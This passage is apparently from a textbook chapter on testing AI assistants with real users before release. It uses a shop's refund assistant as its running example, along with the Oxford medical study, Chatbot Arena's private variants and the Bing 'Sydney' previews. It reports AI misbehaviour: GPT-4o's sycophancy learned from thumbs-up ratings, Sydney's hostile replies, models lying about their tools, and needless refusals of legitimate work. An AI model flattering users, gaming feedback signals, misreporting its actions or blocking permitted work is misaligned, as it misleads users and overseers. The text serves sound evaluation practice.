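The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, with a prompt based on their own findings. The prompt made some habits more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Choosing a more capable model didn't reliably help either.

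Another approach is to train a simulator on messages from real users. The four specialised simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues did poorly, apparently because they struggled to follow complicated briefs. Newer ones are better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the specially trained UserLM-2.0 passed a test of naturalness in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general assistant playing a user, and 100% for real conversations.

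More realistic simulators may produce lower scores. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes earlier work in which training the simulator on real conversations substantially lowered the assistant's apparent performance. A team that switches to a better simulator should therefore test both the current version and the candidate with it, or the candidate may wrongly look worse than the current version.

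The team should also avoid relying on the simulator it used during development. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained assistants with different simulators and then tested them with people. Testing each assistant against simulators it hadn't trained with reproduced the shortfall they saw with people. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore an easy first check for whether an assistant has adapted to a single simulator.

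The shop can validate a simulator by comparing its simulated conversations with real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which draws on 442,516 real sessions, recommends checking both the overall pattern and each conversation. For the overall pattern, the shop could compare the length of messages and how often customers give an order number before the assistant asks. For each conversation, it could check whether the simulated customer kept to the goal and facts in the brief. The second check is not enough alone, because a simulator could pass it every time and still make all 500 customers equally polite.

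Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the candidate beats the current version by 6 points over 500 simulated conversations, but people do no better with it on 60 of the same tasks. Sixty tasks are too few to rule out a 6-point improvement, so the shop should test more of them with people before relying on the simulated result.

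## Testing with real users before release

Suppose the shop invites some customers to try the refund assistant, and one of them has a leaking electric kettle. The assistant correctly says that the customer has 18 days left to return it. The customer then asks whether it's all right to keep using the kettle until they return it, and the assistant says yes, even though a leaking kettle could cause an electric shock. None of the shop's test cases covered this question, because everyone who wrote them was thinking about refunds.

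Real people leave out facts they don't know are important, and they misread correct answers. Replayed conversations contain real requests, including incomplete ones, but they don't show how people would react to the candidate system's replies.

Some effects appear only over weeks of use, so single conversations can't reveal them. The three-week study of sycophantic assistants described earlier found a small drop in people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. At the shop, regular customers might learn that the assistant gives in if they argue for long enough, and the staff who review its refusals might start approving them without looking.

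### A medical study with 1,298 people

An Oxford-led randomised experiment provides the best evidence that good test results may not carry over to real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

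The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind that choice. This produced 600 responses per group.

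The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version of the experiment in which a language model played the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose a level of care about as well as people who used the models, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A team that had tested only the models would have wrongly expected them to help people with these tasks.

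The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, although they had named one about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if people had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

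Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. Elsewhere in the data, two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

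#### Whether other tests predicted the result

The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset that covered the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. On scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher for choosing the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

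The percentages are out of date, because the experiment ran from August to October 2024 and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully or might panic. Naming the condition is a strict measure, since a person can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. The gap between models and people was much smaller in judging the level of care needed, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

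Still, more medical knowledge would not fix the main problem, which was that people left out symptoms and struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. A newer model may well ask better follow-up questions, and a team can find out whether that is enough by repeating the experiment. This isn't especially expensive. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time.

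### Forms of early-user test

An early-user test lets real people use the candidate before its general release. The main forms differ in who takes part, and therefore in what they find:

| Form | Who takes part | What they can find | How their reports mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees, often every day | Broken features, and annoyances that build up over weeks | Staff know what the product can do and word their requests to suit it |
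| Invited experts | For example, doctors, lawyers or security researchers | Errors that ordinary users can't recognise, and ways to misuse the product | Experts hunt for serious failures, so their reports don't show how common those are |
| Opt-in alpha | Volunteers who accept an unfinished version | Unforeseen uses and major faults | Enthusiasts put up with faults that would drive others away |
| Closed beta | A limited group using a nearly finished version | Incomplete requests and misread answers | People who are mildly confused rarely write in |
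| Limited partner preview | A few chosen organisations | Whether the product works with real systems and workloads | Partners have skilled staff and a direct line to the developer |
| Anonymous model on a comparison site | Anyone who visits the site | Which of two answers people prefer, on prompts they choose | Votes record first impressions, and a developer can enter many versions and keep the best |

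These forms work best together. Staff can use the refund assistant first, because they will notice a broken payment screen within an hour, without any customer being affected. As with grading, though, staff know the returns policy too well to judge whether customers will understand a refusal. Experts can check the legal wording, but the shop still needs a closed beta with customers who have never seen the returns policy.

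OpenAI promised to add an opt-in alpha phase after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Such a phase would suit a product that people use every day. It suits refunds less well, since few people would want to spend their free time testing returns.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the comparison site in the last row, has caused the most argument. It shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that in the three months leading up to the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants there and Google tested 10. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

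This matters because a score is an estimate. If a developer enters N variants that are all equally good, each score will be a little too high or too low by chance, and the best of them will probably be too high. With normally distributed errors, the average excess is

E[highest score] − true score = c_N × s

Here s is the standard error of each score, and c_N grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for 2 variants to 1.54 for 10, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

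Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same small model twice without telling the organisers. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 if they are 95% intervals. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

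The site's operator, LMArena, disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also notes that the two scores of the identical model have overlapping margins of error, so they are no evidence of a difference in quality. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the higher of two scores that differ only by luck inflates the result.

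The larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation, and the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that disputes the simulation, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. This seems a fair criticism of the 100-point figure, though not of the general argument.

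The two sides also disagree about what counts as a distortion. If the variants really differ, picking the one voters like best is ordinary product development, and LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. But a variant can win votes because visitors like its style, and the public sees only the winner. LMArena's first reply on social media disappointed the programmer Simon Willison because it did not address what he considered the paper's most interesting point, that developers could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

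Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and LMArena runs the site. Singh and colleagues want every score published and a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It has agreed that, if more than 10 models were in testing at once, it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

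Collecting new votes is the right way to correct for luck, and the shop can do the same. If 40 testers rate five styles of refusal and the shop picks the favourite, that style's rating is probably too high. A new group of testers should rate the chosen style before anyone quotes a rating for it.

### Recruiting testers

The shop should recruit people who resemble its expected customers. It could invite a random sample of people who returned something in the past year, rather than post a notice on its social media page, which would mostly attract its fans. It could then compare those who accept with all its customers on age, first language and whether they shop on a phone or a computer. If too few older customers accept, it can invite more of them.

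The number of testers determines which problems the shop is likely to see. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen testers runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for rare failures in test runs.

| Testers | Problem affects 5% of users | Problem affects 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
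| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Fifty testers are enough to find common problems but will probably miss one that affects one customer in a hundred. Even if none of them has trouble, a problem could still affect up to about 6% of customers, according to the rule of three.

Testers may also not report every problem they meet. If only one in four testers who meet a problem reports it, the chance that at least one of 50 testers reports it falls from 92% to 47% for a problem that each tester has a 5% chance of meeting, and from 40% to 12% for one that each has a 1% chance of meeting. Reading the logs and interviewing the testers can uncover many of the unreported problems, and costs less than recruiting four times as many people.

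Giving each tester more tasks helps find faults that occur at random. If a fault affects one conversation in a hundred, 50 testers having three conversations each have a 78% chance of seeing it at least once. But if it affects only people who use a screen reader, extra conversations with other testers won't reveal it. If 1% of customers use a screen reader, a random group of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. The shop should deliberately recruit a few screen reader users, along with people who read English as a second language, and report their results separately so that they don't distort the overall rates.

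Suppose the shop recruits 50 testers who match its customers and another 10 from these smaller groups. Before the test starts, the shop should try the instructions on two or three people. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots and then rewrote their instructions and changed the scenarios from the third person to the second.

### Set tasks, free use and interviews

Each tester first gets two set tasks, one in which they are due a refund and one in which they aren't. The shop describes each situation without suggesting what to type, because a tester who copies a complete, tidy sentence can't reveal what customers leave out. The team knows the right outcome of each set task, so it can tell whether a tester has misunderstood.

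After that, the testers use the assistant for two weeks however they like, with their own real orders. A question about whether a leaking kettle is safe would come up at this stage. A member of staff approves every payment and checks every refusal during the test, so a mistake by the assistant shouldn't cost anyone money.

The shop logs each message, along with the record the assistant looked up and any payment it tried to make. It also interviews the testers straight after the set tasks. The first questions should be "What did the assistant decide?" and "What would you do now?" If the interviewer begins by asking whether the reply was clear, most people will say yes, including those who misunderstood it.

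In one set task, the assistant refuses a late refund and tells the customer to "reply REVIEW" if the date looks wrong. Suppose 9 of the 50 matched testers say that the shop wants them to review the kettle. Earlier graders missed this, partly because the LLM judge was asked whether a customer would know how to ask staff for a review, which gives away what the word means. Nine out of 50 is 18%, and although the true share of customers could be anywhere from about 9% to 31% with so few testers, the shop should change the word without waiting for a better estimate.

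### Sorting the reports

Someone then has to compare each report with the log and decide what it shows:

| Tester's report | What the log shows | What the shop does | New test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It asked me to rate a broken kettle." | A correct refusal that the tester misread | Replaces REVIEW with CHECK DATE | Every refusal contains the new phrase |
| "It said I could keep using it." | The assistant told the owner of a leaking kettle to carry on | Treats it as urgent | The customer asks the same question, and the reply says to unplug the kettle and stop using it |
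| "It offered me £43." | The reply promised £43.00 for a £34.00 kettle | Reruns the request 100 times to see how often this happens | The exact conversation, run repeatedly |
| "It was unfair to refuse me." | The order was 41 days old and the reply was correct | Passes the complaint about the policy to the manager | None |

A developer who tries the request only once will probably get the right answer, so the £43 report would be easy to dismiss. The log proves that the failure happened, so the repeated runs are needed only to measure how common it is.

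A new test case needs the same care as the original ones. The team removes the tester's personal details, writes a reply that should pass, and checks that the version the tester used fails the case at least some of the time. The team should also try the fix on a few new testers, because a coded check can confirm that the new phrase appears in every refusal but not that customers understand it. Each confirmed failure also needs a named person responsible for it, or the report can sit in a queue until the launch.

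### The early complaints about Bing chat

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Over a million people signed up in the first 48 hours, according to AI News. Within days, testers and journalists were posting the chatbot's hostile and bizarre replies, and it told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. It called itself Sydney, a code name Microsoft had used for years.

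A user reported on Microsoft's own support forum that the Sydney chatbot had written "you are irrelevant and doomed", in a post that Fortune (2023) dates to 23 November 2022. The post contradicts the claim by Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "no one complaining". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, says the user was in India and links to an archived copy of the thread, since the forum is gone.

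When a user in the thread asked how to give feedback, the chatbot reportedly answered, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot or remove it. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who replied on the forum didn't seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

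Early testers therefore met the hostile behaviour before the launch, but it is less clear that Microsoft ignored it. The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies. A spokesperson also told Matsakis that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 and had used the lessons to help develop the new Bing. Perhaps the engineers knew about the problem and Parakhin didn't, or perhaps they learned of it some other way and never saw the forum.

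Either way, the feedback didn't prevent the problem from reaching the much larger preview. The testers in India had used an older model, so a fix for that model might not have worked on its replacement. Microsoft could have checked this in January by running a regression test hundreds of times on the new version. In each run, the user would try to report a fault and then tell the chatbot three times that it was wrong, and every reply would have to stay civil and explain how to send feedback. The new version might still have passed, because arguments on a forum can develop in ways that a short test doesn't reproduce.

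### The dispute over early exposure

A Microsoft spokesperson said in February 2023 that the company was still testing the chatbot and collecting feedback. Developers often defend early releases this way. The defense has some merit because people find faults that prepared tests miss, and the medical study is strong evidence of this.

The same study also shows that a team can learn a lot without putting anyone at risk, because its participants consented and worked on invented illnesses. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with invented scenarios and moving towards realistic conditions only once a model succeeds at them. Set tasks are enough to reveal misread answers. Unforeseen uses are harder to find unless people have some freedom in how they use the system, but a team can give that freedom to a few dozen informed volunteers before releasing the system to the public.

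Critics object that early releases shift the risk onto people who never agreed to it. Someone may never have used a chatbot that invents an accusation about them. They are worse off than a tester who joins a waiting list for a preview, who at least knows that the product is unfinished. But testers may not know what has already gone wrong. Microsoft didn't initially reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India or what users there had reported. Matsakis wants companies to be much more open about such faults, though she doesn't argue that they must withdraw every chatbot that misbehaves.

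Limiting access to a small group reduces these risks but gives its members an advantage, because they can use a better tool before their competitors and the developer adapts it to their needs. The developer can gain an advantage too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on models' answers, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than a third. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

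#### The GPT-5.6 preview

The most restricted recent preview was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June 2026, and it had little to do with whether people could use the product. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that the US government had approved each partner individually. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a milder account, stating that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government and had limited the preview at the government's request.

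The main concern was security. The flagship model, Sol, was OpenAI's most capable yet at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the company wanted to know whether its safeguards would withstand attempts at misuse. The preview admitted organisations that OpenAI and the government trusted, so the participants were not representative of the eventual users. A usability test would have recruited people who resembled those users and watched them work.

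Part of it did resemble a usability test, since OpenAI wanted the partners to report whether they could still finish legitimate work without needless refusals and delays. Safeguards against hacking can also block a programmer trying to repair a fault, because the two kinds of request look alike. Expert partners are well placed to notice this, but a student or a small company might phrase the same request less carefully and be refused where the partners were not.

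OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release on 8 July. Twelve days of restricted access is long enough to find many blocked requests, but too short to learn much about effects that build up over weeks.

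### Consent and vulnerable users

Before people join the shop's test, they should know that they will be talking to an unfinished AI system and that staff will check every decision. They should also know what the shop records, who will read it and how to leave. Burying this information in the terms and conditions is not enough. Secretly switching ordinary customers to the candidate raises harder questions about consent, which also apply to randomised comparisons of two versions.

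Some people need more protection than a consent form gives them. A person in severe pain may follow bad medical advice that a healthy volunteer would simply mark as wrong. A lonely user may become attached to a companion chatbot that the developer plans to switch off after a month. Some tests should still include such people, because they will use the released product and nobody will otherwise know how it affects them. The team can begin with invented scenarios, involve people who work with these users, and have someone ready to step in during live use.

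### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act turns several of these precautions into law for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act generally exempts testing before release, but it doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, which reproduces the law as adopted in 2024, a company that tests a high-risk system outside an official testing programme must meet these conditions, among others:

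- The national authority has approved a testing plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it once by up to six more, if it first notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants have given informed consent, and those who are vulnerable because of age or disability have appropriate protection.
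- Qualified people oversee the test.
- The company can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted. The company has to report serious incidents and is liable for any damage. Consent must be dated and documented, and Mishcon de Reya adds that each participant gets a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt from consent where asking for it might make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved.

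The EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Amendments to the Act, which Steptoe notes came into force on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to meet the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can therefore test systems under these rules well before they have to meet the high-risk requirements.

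The amendments, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, also extend the rules to high-risk AI in a further group of regulated products, including medical devices. They let each country decide whether to allow similar tests for another group, which includes vehicles and aircraft. Laws specific to those products still apply. By 2 August 2027, each country must also have at least one working "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision.

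A refund assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the shop doesn't need an approved plan, although data protection and consumer law still apply to its test. The condition about reversing decisions is worth following anyway. The shop can reasonably let volunteers receive a wrongful refusal, because staff can overturn it the next morning. But bad advice about a leaking kettle could lead to an electric shock, which staff can't undo, so the shop should fix that advice before anyone else tries the assistant.

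## Trial rollouts and the decision to release

Once the shop has fixed what its testers found and the candidate looks ready, it can introduce the candidate gradually. The candidate first answers live requests without anyone seeing its replies, then serves a small share of customers, and is then compared with the current version in a randomised experiment. Suppose the shop has 400 refund conversations a day, and the current version handles all of them.

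### Silent runs on live requests

In a silent run, also called shadow testing, the shop sends each live request to both the current version and the candidate but shows the customer only the current version's reply. This resembles replaying old conversations, except that the requests are new and the candidate runs on the servers it will use after launch. A silent run can reveal that the candidate takes 40 seconds to answer when 50 customers write at once.

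As in a replay, the candidate needs a fake payment service and a copy of the order records as they stood when the conversation began. Otherwise, the current version may already have paid the refund by the customer's second message, and the candidate would then find the refund in the records and refuse to pay it again.

After a week, the shop has 2,800 pairs of first replies. If the two versions made different decisions in 84 of them, staff can read all 84 and decide which version was right in each. They should also read 100 of the remaining pairs, chosen at random, because both versions can make the same mistake. Later replies are harder to compare because the customer is responding to the live version's earlier replies, which may differ from the candidate's.

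Customers never see the candidate's replies in a silent run, so the run can't show whether customers would misread them. If another company hosts the candidate, the shop is also sending that company real customers' messages, so it needs the same data protection arrangements as for a live system.

### A small share of customers

The next step is a canary release, in which the candidate answers a few customers. It is meant to catch serious faults while they can affect only a few people, and the right share of users to include depends on how many there are. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025 at 500 million, so even 1% would have been 5 million people. For the shop, 1% is four conversations a day, which gives it only about a 25% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred within a week. With 5% of customers, or 140 conversations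 a week, the chance is about 76%.

The shop should randomly assign each customer account to a version, so that nobody changes version halfway through a conversation. It also keeps the current version running so that, if something goes wrong, it can move everybody back within minutes, which is called a rollback. A rollback doesn't recover money the candidate has paid out or correct bad advice that a customer has already followed, so staff should keep checking every decision at this stage.

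### Sample sizes for an A/B test

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Both groups use the product over the same weeks, so a sale or a faulty batch of kettles affects them about equally.

Many products let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If p₁ and p₂ are the thumbs-down rates the team wants to tell apart, each group needs

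n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With 5% significance and 80% power, the first factor is again about 7.85. To detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the team needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002², or roughly 80,000 rated replies per group. If users rate one reply in 20, each group needs 1.6 million replies.

The shop would need more than five years to collect that many ratings. With half the customers in each group and one conversation in five rated, it would collect 40 ratings a day per group. In four weeks it could detect only a change close to a doubling, from 2% to 4%, which takes about 1,140 ratings per group. It would learn more by having staff grade a random sample of conversations from both groups, or by counting how often a review overturns a refusal.

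The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent, but a user who dislikes the assistant's tone may give a thumbs-down every time. One user's ratings form a cluster, like several rewordings of one email. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 2.2 times as many ratings, or about 178,000 from about 35,500 users. The number rises further if a few people rate everything.

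Ratings can mislead even in a huge sample, because people choose whether to give them. If the candidate's chatty style prompts more happy customers to press thumbs-up, the share of ratings that are thumbs-down will fall even if just as many customers are unhappy. The team should also count thumbs-down as a share of all conversations.

Companies seldom ask people before enrolling them in an A/B test. A test exposes fewer people to the new version's faults than releasing it to everyone, which the companies could lawfully do, but customers who get the new version still bear a risk they didn't choose. The shop should therefore state on the chat page that it tries out new versions, and let anyone ask for a member of staff instead.

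### Stopping at the first good result

If two versions are equally good and the team checks the results once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference. If it checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 14%, because random variation can produce a significant difference at any of the checks. With ten checks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%.

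Stopping early also exaggerates real differences. After 16,000 of the 80,000 ratings, a difference has to be about 0.31 percentage points to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.2 points and the test stops there with a significant result, the team will report a difference at least 1.5 times the true one.

Sequential tests allow early checks by demanding stronger evidence at each of them, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Two common designs, both from the 1970s, set these limits for five checks:

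| Share of data collected | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a test that runs to the end needs about 23% more data than one with a single check. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only about 3% more, because it allows early stopping only when the result is overwhelming. Other methods, developed from Wald's test, let the team check after every rating.

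The team can sensibly set a strict limit for stopping the trial because the candidate looks better and a looser one for stopping because it looks worse. Stopping on weak evidence of harm delays the release by a few days, whereas stopping on weak evidence of improvement gives every user a product that may be no better than the current one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-run A/B test can still favour a version that should not be released. The best-documented example is the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

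OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

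The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual reviews:

- Offline evaluations scored it on sets of test prompts for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts on the staff spent time talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI mostly used its tests for invented facts and deception to track progress, not to block launches.
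- A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

OpenAI also checks potentially frontier models for severe risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people attack the models to find weaknesses.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns.

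The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the update HH. It stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going.

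According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the people who decided on the release may have known less than the testers.

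The rollback also had a weakness, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had implied was too sycophantic as well. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A team that discovers a new kind of fault should test the old version for it before rolling back.

### Why the reviews let it through

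In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test had the same fault as the training. Both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test could hardly serve as an independent check on a model that had learned to earn them. A longer test might have helped, but only slowly, because in the study described earlier, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant had only a small effect on people.

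A second explanation is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It could have had one, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But a bad score would have stopped the launch only if OpenAI had decided beforehand that it should. Under the arrangements of the time, the score might have been treated like those from the deception tests, which people tracked but did not have to act on.

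The experiments on flattering advice and the A/B test suggest that users like what harms them, but the most vocal users complained about the update almost at once. These users may have been unusual, or people may enjoy a compliment in one reply and tire of compliments by the tenth. The A/B average may also have hidden a large minority who disliked the flattery from the start, like the minority in the earlier experiment on choosing an assistant.

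In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake in deciding to launch was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees and describes the launch as the wrong call.

Heeding testers' concerns may look right only in hindsight, because testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad and 18 good, so more than two thirds of their objections would be false alarms. Their objections wouldn't justify cancelling every update they dislike, but would easily justify spending two days reading transcripts.

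The decision rule seems the most useful of the four explanations, because only it would have helped with a fault nobody had thought to measure. The missing test comes second, since it could have replaced a vague feeling with a measurement within days. Better metrics would also have helped, but a new metric is likely to miss some faults too.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to add an opt-in alpha phase before some launches.

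OpenAI has measured more behaviour since then. It sped up its work on sycophancy tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. By 2026 OpenAI was using deployment simulations to forecast how often a new model would invent facts or lie about its tools.

But a forecast can block a launch only if someone has set a limit. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model described earlier because of bad behaviour. That decision was in the spirit of the promise, although it affected the company's own staff and the misbehaviour wasn't flattery. The GPT-5.6 preview doesn't count as the promised alpha phase, because OpenAI hand-picked partner organisations instead of taking volunteers from among ordinary users. The clearest proof that OpenAI is keeping the promise would be for it to delay a public launch over a model's personality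 or honesty despite good A/B results.

The commercial pressure persists. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### A written release rule for the refund assistant

The shop can avoid arguing about standards on the eve of a launch by writing its rule before anyone sees the candidate's final results. Any one of these findings blocks the release, however good the others are:

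1. In any test, a payment larger than the item's price, or to a card the customer didn't pay with, gets past the shop's code.
2. The candidate fails 16 or more of 200 new routine refund requests.
3. In 300 runs of the test cases about dangerous products, any reply tells a customer to keep using one.
4. By the shop's best estimate, customers understand fewer than 95% of refusals.
5. Three or more testers independently raise the same concern, or one member of the returns team raises a serious one, and nobody has yet investigated it.

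The fifth criterion covers faults that the first four don't. It blocks the launch until someone has looked into the concern, so a false alarm delays the shop's update by days but doesn't cancel it.

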